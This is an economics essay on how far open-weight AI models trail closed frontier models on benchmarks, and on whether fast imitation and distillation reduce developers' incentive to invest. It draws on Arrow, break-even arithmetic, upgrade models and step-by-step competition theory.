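Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four. A separate index gave a similar result at the end of the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

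Narrower tests usually show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, the largest comparison of tests, covers 17 benchmarks, including eight with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result on assembling IKEA furniture, which tests visual and spatial reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both estimate the lag in cybersecurity.

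| Ability tested | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Various, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
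| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then shortened. This broadly agrees with an account from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. It does not claim that the two models are equally good at this.

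### Why the measurements differ

Some of the differences come from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. An average over several months is therefore longer than the lag on release days.

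A short lag behind the leader's newest model can also obscure how long its earlier models went unmatched. K3.1 Pro's weights were released 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which it matched, but it also overtook Claude Fable 5, on sale since June 9. If no other open-weight model had matched Fable 5 in the meantime, Fable 5 had kept its lead over them for 148 days. The commercial lead can end before the weights are public. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so Fable 5.1 had a paid rival after 52 days.

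The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower figure would put it about eight months behind the closed frontier, and the higher one would put it ahead of every closed model then on sale. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller than this range implies, because errors in the index affect open and closed models alike, but it is still large compared with the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month one.

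Benchmarks also go out of date. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a weaker model can catch up on the test while remaining worse at harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses a different set of tests for each period. By its measure, open-weight models did not match OpenAI's GPT-4o until December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already matched it in July 2024. The lag behind GPT-4o was seven months or just over two, depending on the tests.

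### Benchmarks that flatter followers

Open-weight models were about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that common benchmarks make followers look better than they are. Developers can train on published questions, or similar ones, and improve their scores without making the model much more useful, but they can't easily do this with private questions.

Distillation may make this problem worse, since a follower can concentrate on skills that benchmarks test. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests they target and poorly elsewhere, and notes that OpenAI's own mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Lambert adds that Chinese developers pay special attention to benchmarks because they need good scores to win recognition. However, the private tests may cover different abilities, which is hard to rule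 out with only 17 benchmarks in total.

The longer lag estimates are probably more accurate for customers with difficult work, while the shorter ones are more relevant to work that resembles the tests, such as solving a well-defined programming problem.

### Unreleased models

Published comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released publicly. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, counting from April adds about two months to Ergo's lag.

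Followers have unreleased models too, so the published lag understates the real one only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. Leaders have some reason to do so, because a follower can't distil a model it has no access to, while the leader can use the model to produce training data and speed up its own research. But a private model earns nothing from the general public, so the lead that matters for current sales is the one between models that customers can buy.

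### Rivals at the frontier

Closed models from rival companies often match a leader before open-weight models do. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 23 days later, scored 153.7. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with nearly equal scores on the same day, and two weeks later Google released one that scored slightly higher.

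The leading companies catch up with each other in weeks by spending enormous amounts, while followers take months and spend much less. The leaders would still compete with each other if nobody imitated them, so followers don't account for the whole loss of a lead. Their main effect is to bring a much cheaper model to market some months later.

### Imitation in other industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner estimated in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) that imitation costs about 65 percent as much as innovation and takes about 70 percent as long. Imitation in AI looks much cheaper if only training is counted. Distillation that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three to five reduces the training cost to between 20 and 33 percent of the original. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of the computing power of o1.

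These figures leave out much of what imitators pay for. The three American agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The cost of experiments is a larger omission. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on experiments and $200 million on a final training run. A follower that spends $400 million on experiments and $50 million on its final run pays 37.5 percent as much as the leader. If its experiments cost $730 million instead, it pays 65 percent, the share that Mansfield and his colleagues found.

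Company budgets suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. In April 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored almost exactly the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. In 2025 Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic, which spent less than OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the American companies' computing bills also include serving many more customers. Even so, a follower content to stay several months behind can probably do so for well under 65 percent of the leader's cost.

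AI imitation is probably quicker too. The four months between the o1 preview and R1 would be 70 percent of the original development time only if OpenAI had developed o1 in less than six months. But DeepSeek may have started work before it saw o1, in which case its own development took longer than four months.

Imitation could become more expensive. If Lambert is right that reinforcement learning will account for a growing share of a model's performance, followers will have to pay for more of the training themselves.

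## The case that imitation removes the incentive to improve models

If a follower can match a frontier model within months, at well below the leader's cost, the leader may earn too little to justify building the next model. The economic theory behind this worry is more than sixty years old.

### Arrow's argument about copying

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which can cost a lot to discover but very little to pass on. An inventor who sells it can lose control of it to the first buyer, who can copy it for almost nothing and resell it. The inventor can keep it secret instead, but then no other firm can use it, even though some might use it better.

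Once a discovery exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But if everyone can, nobody profits from paying for the research. Patents and secrecy restore the reward by restricting use. Arrow concluded that a market economy will invest too little in research and underuse the discoveries that inventors manage to protect. Risk adds to the problem, because insurance against a failed project would weaken the incentive to succeed.

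Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of an innovation's value that its maker keeps. Arrow doubted that any law could make it complete, because firms reveal part of what they know whenever they use it. In his example, a firm discovers, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor might then test chemically related metals. That inventor is using the first firm's discovery and in principle should pay for it, but a patent system that tracked every such debt would be impossibly complicated.

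An AI developer faces an unusually bad version of this problem because a rival could train on any answer it sells. David Rosenthal argues in *Distilling The Moat* (2026) that neither copyright nor patents protect a closed model, which leaves its developer with trade secrecy and terms of service. But Arrow's argument applies better to published weights, which anyone can copy exactly, than to distillation, which saves a follower only part of the cost of a model.

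Arrow concluded that firms invest less than would be best for society, not that they invest nothing. There is some evidence that AI developers underinvest even now, when spending is enormous. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter to estimate how buyers choose between models. A developer that releases a better model takes revenue from its rivals, which can make it invest too much. But it also gives buyers benefits they don't pay for, which has the opposite effect. In the paper's theoretical model, the revenue taken from rivals is only three-quarters as large as the benefit buyers don't pay for, so developers invest too little. This result depends on simplifying assumptions about demand and pricing.

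### The break-even condition

The argument becomes more precise for a company with a single product. Let *R* be the monthly rent from a new model, *L* the number of months before a rival matches it, and *F* the cost of building it. If the rent ends completely when the rival arrives, the company invests only if

*R* × *L* > *F*.

Suppose a developer that earns nothing now can spend $3 billion on a model that will earn $500 million a month until a rival matches it. The developer breaks even after six months. A twelve-month lead brings in $6 billion, for a profit of $3 billion. A three-month lead brings in only $1.5 billion, so the developer loses $1.5 billion and would do better not to build the model.

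Investors also expect a return for waiting. If they put in the $3 billion one year before sales begin and want 20 percent a year, the model has to earn $3.6 billion, which takes a little over seven months. The risk of failure matters even more. If only half of such projects produce a model worth selling, each success has to pay for two attempts, which takes twelve months. Open-weight models trail by three or four months on broad measures of capability, which would be far too short a lead for this developer to recover its investment.

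Most developers can choose how much to spend. The next table shows three options. The more expensive models earn more, but not in proportion to their cost. The last four columns show the profit or loss for leads of different lengths.

| Cost of the model | Monthly rent | 15 months | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $250 million | +$2.75 billion | +$1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.25 billion |
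| $3 billion | $500 million | +$4.5 billion | +$2 billion | $0 | −$1.5 billion |
| $6 billion | $750 million | +$5.25 billion | +$1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$3.75 billion |

With a fifteen-month lead, the developer profits most from building the $6 billion model. With ten months it chooses the $3 billion model, with six months the $1 billion model, and with three months it builds nothing. Faster imitation reduces its spending in steps and ends it only when even the cheapest model is unprofitable. This supports the claim that developers will spend less better than it supports the claim that they will stop. But if customers would pay only for a model that cost at least $3 billion to build, cutting the lead from ten months to six would leave the developer with no profitable model to build.

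Rents also tend to fade gradually instead of ending on a single day. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks, counting from about a month after launch, and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. In a market of constant size, income that starts at $500 million a month and halves every twelve weeks totals about $2 billion, the same as the income from a four-month lead. The developer in the example would then lose $1 billion.

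A growing market can make up for a model's shrinking share of it. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median frontier model still on sale after a year was earning only 8 percent less in dollars. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as the leading developers' own revenue, the model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. A developer may also keep earning the rent for a time after a rival arrives if computing capacity is scarce, which is why Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* calls the alarm about cheap Chinese models overblown.

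### Who makes the argument about AI

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led many people to apply this reasoning to AI. The best-known version came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In a post that Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reproduces, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure).

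Chizhik (2026) explains in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball was distinguishing the spread of AI from its development. He thought open-weight models helped capable AI spread about as well as closed ones did, but slowed development by discouraging expensive training runs. He suggested that eventually only governments might pay for frontier models. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to practical use is also a form of progress. Chilson was disagreeing about what people should want to speed up, and his reply doesn't address Ball's claim about investment.

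Ball's employer competes with open-weight models, but some of the people who agreed with him favour such models. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Ball was right about the economics. Lambert argued that lower margins could leave developers with less profit to reinvest, and could also make it harder to raise money because investors would expect the companies to be worth less. He doubted that either effect would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomed the slowdown he expected because it would give people more time to deal with the risks of new capabilities.

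A developer that spends more than it earns depends on new money, and investors decide how much to provide by looking years ahead. Convincing evidence that followers can keep up could therefore shrink the developer's next budget long before it loses any sales. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) similarly listed the companies' valuations and the case for ever-larger data centres among the things K3 put under pressure.

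Mowshowitz agreed that open-weight models reduce the financial reward for innovation, but he believes they also sped up progress in the past by giving every other developer something to build on. The break-even condition can account for both effects, since published research can lower the cost of the next model, *F*, while imitation shortens the lead, *L*. If a developer's lead falls by half but borrowed methods also halve the cost of its next model, its incentive to invest is no weaker.

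Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes a contest in which American companies pay to advance the frontier, while Chinese companies take the results through fraud and then use state support to win customers around the world. He compares this with what happened in steel, solar power and shipbuilding. He objects to the fraud, not to low prices, and writes that protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from competition is not in the national interest. He also thinks stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

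Fedasiuk's distinction matters for law and fairness but not for the break-even condition. A rival that matches a model after eight months shortens the lead by the same amount whether it did honest research or used thousands of fake accounts. Anyone who relies on the incentive argument alone would therefore have to regard lawful competition as harmful too. To object only to distillation, they need another reason, such as the fraud itself or evidence that rivals would have taken much longer without distillation.

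Francis (2026), in Palladium Magazine, comes closest to the strongest version of the argument. He warns that free Chinese models could destroy American labs' incentive to develop new ones, with serious consequences for US military power. Like Arrow, he proposes public money as a remedy, though he says it may be unnecessary because customers might keep paying more for American models.

Thomas Kirk's essay *Unit economics vs. the singularity* reverses the order Ball expects, with slower progress leading to lower profits. A leader can avoid a price war as long as its model keeps improving, but if progress slows, cheap distilled models catch up. Kirk suggests that Anthropic's profit margin might then be closer to Walmart's 3 percent than to Microsoft's 43 percent. He thinks government restrictions on new models could cause such a slowdown. If both Ball and Kirk are right, lower profits and slower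 progress would reinforce each other. But Kirk's reasoning, like Nicolas's, also implies that until progress slows, a leader has a strong motive to keep improving its model.

### The appeal of second place

*Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, by the blogger ignacyr (2026), suggests that distillation has made second place so cheap that companies may lose interest in first, as cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The essay's evidence on cost is weak because ignacyr infers that Moonshot's K3 was cheap to develop from the low price of using it, and that price also depends on serving costs and on how much profit Moonshot chose to make.

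The reasoning is still useful because it gives a stricter test than breaking even. A company that could either lead or follow will lead only if leading is more profitable. Suppose leading costs $3 billion and brings in $4 billion, while following costs $400 million and brings in $2 billion. Leading makes a $1 billion profit, but following makes $1.6 billion.

But if every company waits, there is no new model to copy, and nobody makes the $1.6 billion. Any one of them could then do better by leading and making $1 billion. Cheap imitation can therefore delay investment while each company hopes another will go first, but it doesn't end investment as long as leading is profitable. The best-funded companies also have less reason to wait if they sell mainly to customers who want the most capable model, because coming second would earn them much less.

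### Taylor's model of upgrades

A frontier developer usually already sells a model and must decide whether to upgrade it. Jessica Taylor analysed that decision in her 2024 essay *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*. In her theoretical model, one company sells closed models to identical customers, who could use a free open model instead. Spending *x* dollars on training produces a model worth *f*(*x*) dollars a day to each customer, and serving it costs nothing.

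If training the best open model cost *x* and training the company's model cost a larger amount, *y*, each customer will pay up to *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day. From *n* customers over *m* days, the company earns

*n* × *m* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

A better open model raises *f*(*x*) and lowers this income. Suppose the company is considering an upgrade to a model with a training cost of *z*. The upgrade would add

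*n* × *m* × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*))

to its income. The value of the open model no longer appears, because it takes the same amount from the company's income whether or not the company upgrades. An open model that is already available, and worse than the company's present one, therefore has no effect on the decision. A start-up with nothing to sell is in a different position. It would earn *n* × *m* × (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) from the same model, so a better open model directly reduces its reason to enter the market.

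The established company's decision does change if a better open model is coming. Suppose the company has 10 million customers and is planning the next 300 days. Its present model is worth $3 a day to each customer, and the current open model is worth $1. It could make a small upgrade, to a model worth $3.50, or a large one, to a model worth $6. It then learns that an open model worth $4 will appear after 100 days.

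| Upgrade | Added income if the open model stays the same | Added income if a better open model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Small, to $3.50 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Large, to $6 | $9 billion | $7 billion |

After day 100, the small upgrade earns nothing because the free model is better, while the large one still earns $2 a day from each customer. If the small upgrade costs $1 billion, news of the free model turns an expected profit of $500 million into a loss of $500 million. If the large one costs $5 billion, its expected profit falls from $4 billion to $2 billion, so it is still worth building. Expected imitation therefore discourages modest improvements most, because only an improvement that goes beyond the next open model keeps earning after that model arrives. But it would also stop the large upgrade if that upgrade cost $8 billion.

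Taylor concluded that better open models either reduce a company's incentive to race or leave it unchanged. *Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical study of AI growth and renewable energy, reaches a similar result. It finds that competition makes revenue rise more slowly as capability increases, so each developer gains less from a further improvement. But if the potential market is large enough, demand is still the main factor in how capable developers choose to make their models.

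### A head start in a simulation

A lead can affect which technology a company chooses as well as how much it spends. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates two companies that learn from their users, as search engines do. Each company has ten versions of its service and does not know which one users will like best. It can always offer the version that looks best so far, or it can sometimes try others. Trying others gives some users a worse experience now but helps the company improve later.

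The 2,000 simulated users arrive one at a time and choose the company that satisfied more of its last 100 users. Each company tries to attract as many users as possible and chooses one of three methods for doing so. The "greedy" method never experiments deliberately. The second tries a random version 5 percent of the time. The most advanced, Thompson sampling, favours versions that seem promising or that the company knows little about. It produces the best service in the long run if there is no competitor.

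In one set of simulations where both companies started together, a company that experimented using Thompson sampling attracted only 29 percent of users against a greedy rival. Its early experiments damaged its reputation, so fewer users came and it had less data to learn from. When one company instead had 200 extra users to itself before the other arrived, Thompson sampling became its best choice whatever the newcomer did. Against a greedy newcomer, it won 88 percent of the remaining users with Thompson sampling, compared with 70 percent if it was greedy too. Users as a whole also got better service than when the companies started together.

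The simulation suggests that a temporary lead can encourage better technology, because a company can experiment while its customers have nowhere else to go. A frontier developer with a comfortable lead might similarly risk an unproven design that it would avoid if a rival were about to overtake it. Taylor's theoretical model suggests the opposite, because a rival's approach makes small, safe improvements unprofitable. The simulation has no prices or research costs, so it can't show whether the profits from a lead would cover the cost of a new AI model. It also doesn't support permanent protection. The researchers assumed that a company with no prospect of competition would use the greedy method because it is the easiest to run.

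### What the break-even condition leaves out

The developer in the $3 billion example earned nothing before it invested. A company with a successful model has to compare its profit from a new model with what it would earn by keeping the old one. Arrow made this point in the same paper as his argument about copying. A monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old profit, he reasoned, so it has less reason to invent than an outsider with no existing profit to lose. Let *B* be what the company would earn over the same period without the new model. It then invests only if

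(*R* × *L*) − *F* > *B*.

Suppose the company's current model earns $300 million a month, and a new one would replace it. Without imitation, either model would earn its full rent for twelve months. The new model would make $3 billion after its development cost, but the old one would make $3.6 billion, so the company does not invest. Now suppose that rivals have already matched the old model and would match the new one after eight months. The company earns nothing if it keeps the old model and $1 billion if it builds the new one, so it invests. Imitation has made the company much poorer but has given it a reason to improve its model. If rivals could match the new model after three months, however, the company would lose $1.5 billion by building it and so would not invest.

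Zhang and colleagues measured a quick loss of revenue share, which suggests that a developer with no new model would soon earn much less than its rivals. *B* would then be small, at least among customers who switch as easily as OpenRouter's.

The condition also leaves out the capability a company can carry over from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated capability loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year, compared with 96 percent for an individual model. A model that loses money can therefore be worth building if it makes its successors cheaper or better, though competitors will imitate those successors too.

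Finally, the condition treats the length of the lead as fixed, but it depends on what other companies do. If a leader stops investing, followers that relied on distilling its models have less to learn from, and a developer that keeps investing could have a longer lead than before. Competitors can also hurry each other. A reader's comment on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* suggests that a company expecting a free equivalent of GPT-4 would rush to release something better before its customers stopped paying. Another reader argues that people who found companies are unusually confident of success, so poor profit prospects would take a long time to slow them down. A third expects free models to encourage governments that had thought they were too far behind. These governments might spend much more on AI if their researchers could learn from such a model and come close to the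 frontier.

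## How repeated competition changes the conclusion

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as a firm's profit if it invests minus its profit if it doesn't. By this measure, some imitation strengthened the incentive for the developer that could spend $3 billion to replace a model earning $300 million a month with one earning $500 million a month. Very fast imitation removed that incentive.

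That example set the imitation lag of each model separately, but faster imitation usually affects old and new models alike. The next table assumes that rivals match every model the same number of months after its release. The old model has been on sale for eight months, and both models will be obsolete in twelve months, when a new generation arrives.

| Imitation lag | Year's income with the new model | Year's income without it | Gain | Gain minus cost |
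|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months or more | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 16 months | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 12 months | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| 8 months | $4 billion | $0 | $4 billion | +$1 billion |
| 6 months | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion | $0 |
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

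The developer profits from building the model only if the lag is between six and eighteen months. With a shorter lag it cannot recover the cost, and with a longer one its lead is already secure enough that the new model isn't worth building. The upper limit exists only because models go out of date quickly. If a developer with a secure lead could sell the new model for two years instead of one, it would gain $4.8 billion and would build the model even without a threat from rivals.

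Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from less than six months to more than six months. But the costs and rents in the example are invented, so we can't use it to determine whether real developers are above or below the six-month threshold.

### Leaders that wait and leaders that hurry

Economists call the safe leader's reluctance the replacement effect, after Arrow's argument about monopolists. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described an opposing force, known as preemption. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains that a monopolist that innovates remains a monopolist, while a newcomer has to share the market. The monopolist may therefore pay more for the innovation than the newcomer would, to keep the newcomer out.

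Suppose a challenger could build the new model instead of the leader. If the leader builds it, the leader earns $500 million a month. If the challenger builds it, the two compete, and the challenger earns $250 million a month while the leader earns $100 million. Over twelve months, getting the new model is worth $4.8 billion to the leader and $3 billion to the challenger. Without the challenger, it was worth only $2.4 billion to the leader, so the threat doubles the leader's incentive to build it.

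In general, let *M* be the leader's profit if it gets the innovation. If the challenger gets it instead, let *L* be the leader's profit and *C* the challenger's. The leader gains *M* − *L* from winning and the challenger gains *C*, so the leader has more to gain if

*M* > *L* + *C*.

This usually holds, because two competitors together make less profit than one monopolist does. Griffith and Van Reenen also report some evidence for it from their earlier research with Richard Blundell on British companies, which found that an innovation raised a company's stock market value by much more if the company already had a high market share.

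But the threat has to be believable. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in theories of this type, where the outcome of research is certain, a tiny advantage can let the leader behave like a monopolist and still keep its rival out. The follower knows the leader would win any race, so it does not start one, and the leader does not need to hurry.

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result. When nobody knows when the research will succeed, the leader keeps its old income until somebody makes the discovery. If the leader makes the discovery a month sooner, it loses a month of that income, while a challenger with nothing to sell has no income to lose. The leader therefore invests less than the challenger if the winner would take most of the market. In her 1984 reply to Gilbert and Newbery, *Uncertain innovation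 and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum concluded that the established firm would get the patent less than half the time, so lasting monopoly was less of a worry than they had suggested.

Makers of hard disk drives behaved more as Arrow and Reinganum would expect. Griffith and Van Reenen describe Mitsuru Igami's study of the industry from 1981 to 1998, which found that established firms innovated less than new ones. The established firms had lower costs and a motive to preempt their rivals, but they did not want to take sales from their own products.

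Preemption is probably weak in frontier AI too, because releasing a model first does not stop others from building an equivalent. Gilbert and Newbery wrote about a patent that only one firm could own. An AI developer has a better chance of preempting its rivals by buying scarce chips first.

### Rivals that are level

Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a long race between two firms in 1987. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows. They later worked with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to apply this idea to how imitation affects economic growth. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models an economy in which every industry has two firms. Each innovation moves a firm one step ahead by lowering its costs, and a follower has to draw level before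 it can take the lead.

Firms with equally advanced technology have the most to gain from an innovation. They sell similar products at similar cost, so competition keeps their profits low. A firm that moves one step ahead can earn more, which is called the escape-competition effect. A firm that is already far ahead earns most of the available profit and gains little from another step. A follower that catches up gains only a share of a low-profit market and the chance to take the lead later.

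Each firm in the theory chooses an effort *x*, the number of innovations it can expect to make in a year. This costs β*x*²/2, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A follower draws level at the rate *x* + *h*, where *h* is the ease of imitation. Even a follower that spends nothing on research catches up after an average of 1/*h* years. In the simplest version, a lead can never exceed one step, and the effort *x*₀ of each level firm satisfies

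*x*₀²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x*₀ = Γ/β,

where *r* is the interest rate and Γ is the extra yearly profit from moving ahead. Easier imitation has the same effect as a higher interest rate, since both reduce the value of future profits from a lead. It therefore makes level firms try less hard.

But imitation also makes firms level more often. When they are level, two firms are trying to advance the frontier, while in the simplest version a leader does no research at all because it cannot get further ahead. If *s* is the share of time that the firms are level, the frontier advances

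2 × *s* × *x*₀

times a year. Easier imitation raises *s* and lowers *x*₀. Suppose a leader earns four times as much as each of two level firms, a follower earns nothing, the interest rate is zero and Γ/β is 0.375. Solving the equations then gives the following results.

| Average wait for free copying | Effort of each level firm (innovations a year) | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per decade |
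|---|---|---|---|
| No free copying | 0.87 | 21% | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 42% | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 0.32 | 64% | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 0.18 | 85% | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 0.09 | 96% | 1.8 |

Without free copying, firms try very hard when they are level, but one firm is ahead nearly four-fifths of the time. With free copying after three months, the firms are almost always level but hardly try. The frontier moves fastest when the lag before free copying is between these two cases. The best lag depends on invented figures for profits and research costs, so the table can't be used to find the best lag for AI.

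The full version allows leads of any size. Aghion and colleagues solved it by computer, using values that roughly matched American growth and research spending since the Second World War. They found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth and that a lot always slows it, eventually to zero. Even a little imitation can slow growth in industries where the two firms' products are nearly perfect substitutes and level firms therefore earn almost nothing.

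Frontier AI may be close to this exception, because many customers can easily switch between equally good models. But models' different strengths and a shortage of chips can still keep prices up.

Aghion and colleagues also considered what happens if a follower can learn only from innovations that the leader has put on the market. A leader may then hold back a finished innovation, though never one that would put it only one step ahead. Their conclusions about growth did not change. An AI developer can similarly hold back a finished model by keeping it private.

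### The inverted U

*Competition, Imitation and Growth* separates competition, which is how closely two firms' products can replace each other, from imitation, which is how easily a follower can copy the leader. In that theory, more competition usually speeds up growth because firms that are level earn less and so have more reason to pull ahead. In a later version of the theory, *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation can rise with competition and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

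When competition is weak, firms with equal technology earn good profits and feel little pressure to innovate, so industries stay level for a long time. More competition gives these firms a reason to innovate, because pulling ahead lets them escape it. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a follower. More competition then discourages the follower from innovating, because catching up would earn it very little.

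Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. To measure competition, they subtracted a financing cost from each company's operating profit, divided the result by sales, and averaged this margin across the industry. They treated low margins as a sign of strong competition.

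Innovation peaked where margins were about 5 percent, close to the middle of the sample. Because a successful invention can also raise a company's margin, the economists needed changes in competition that innovation had not caused. They used privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority, and the upside-down U remained. It also appeared when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

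Two further predictions held up. Technology gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were more evenly matched in technology.

Their measure of competition does not work for AI developers. Anthropic's operating profit was about 8 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would put it fairly near the peak if financing costs are ignored. OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue, which would make its market more competitive than perfect competition. Its losses mostly reflect spending on research and free users.

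Later research has produced mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the upside-down U, and others from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on it. In 2013, Hashmi found that more competition was associated with less innovation in American data, while in 2017 Beneito and colleagues found the opposite in Spanish data. Correa argued in 2012 that the original result came from a badly specified statistical model. He found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States created a new appeals court for patent cases, and no relationship afterwards.

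Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the upside-down U "has held up reasonably well", but that competition increases innovation on average. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so she is not neutral. The theory is also hard to test because it can fit very different results. When Chinese imports increased, European companies facing more of them patented more, while similar American companies patented less. Both findings fit if European markets began on the rising side of the curve and American markets on the falling side, but researchers suggested this after seeing the results.

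### Innovations that build on one another

A company that copies a rival can help that rival if it also makes improvements. James Bessen and Eric Maskin argued this in 2009 about industries where each innovation builds on the last and different firms try different approaches. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025) summarises Bessen and Maskin's conclusion that both the inventor and society can be better off without patents in such industries. The imitator may have useful ideas that the inventor lacks, and the inventor can build on them.

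Suppose a firm makes $1 billion from each improvement, after paying for the search for the next one. That search succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the series ends when a search fails. Working alone, the firm can expect 2.5 improvements, worth $2.5 billion. Now suppose a rival copies every improvement and searches independently, with the same chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 84 percent, which raises the expected number of improvements to 6.25. If competition leaves each firm with $450 million per improvement, the first firm can expect $2.8 billion, which is more than it would make alone even though it earns less than half as much from each improvement.

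If competition leaves each firm with only $200 million per improvement, the first firm expects $1.25 billion and would prefer to have no rival. It would also lose from being copied if the rival added no ideas of its own. Some AI followers, including DeepSeek, publish ideas that the leaders can use. A company that distils a leader's model and sells a cheaper version without publishing anything new only reduces the leader's income.

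Bessen and Maskin's argument favours weak protection where followers have good ideas of their own. But in 2012 Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit, using a step-by-step theory like that of Aghion and his colleagues, found that the best policy gives stronger protection to firms that are further ahead. Protecting a firm three steps ahead also encourages firms one or two steps ahead to innovate, because they want to reach the protected position. Protecting small leads as strongly would reduce the time that firms are level, which is when they try hardest.

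For AI, this would mean protecting a developer with a twelve-month lead more strongly than one with a two-month lead. This policy would be hard to apply because estimates of the same lead can differ by several months. It would also protect the company that already has the most market power, which competition authorities might reasonably oppose.

### Intel and AMD

Studies of single industries avoid some of the problems of comparing very different ones. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, examined the market for personal computer processors, where Intel and AMD made about 95 percent of sales. They used prices, sales, speeds and research spending from 1993 to 2004 to estimate what customers valued and how efficiently each company innovated. They then simulated the industry without AMD.

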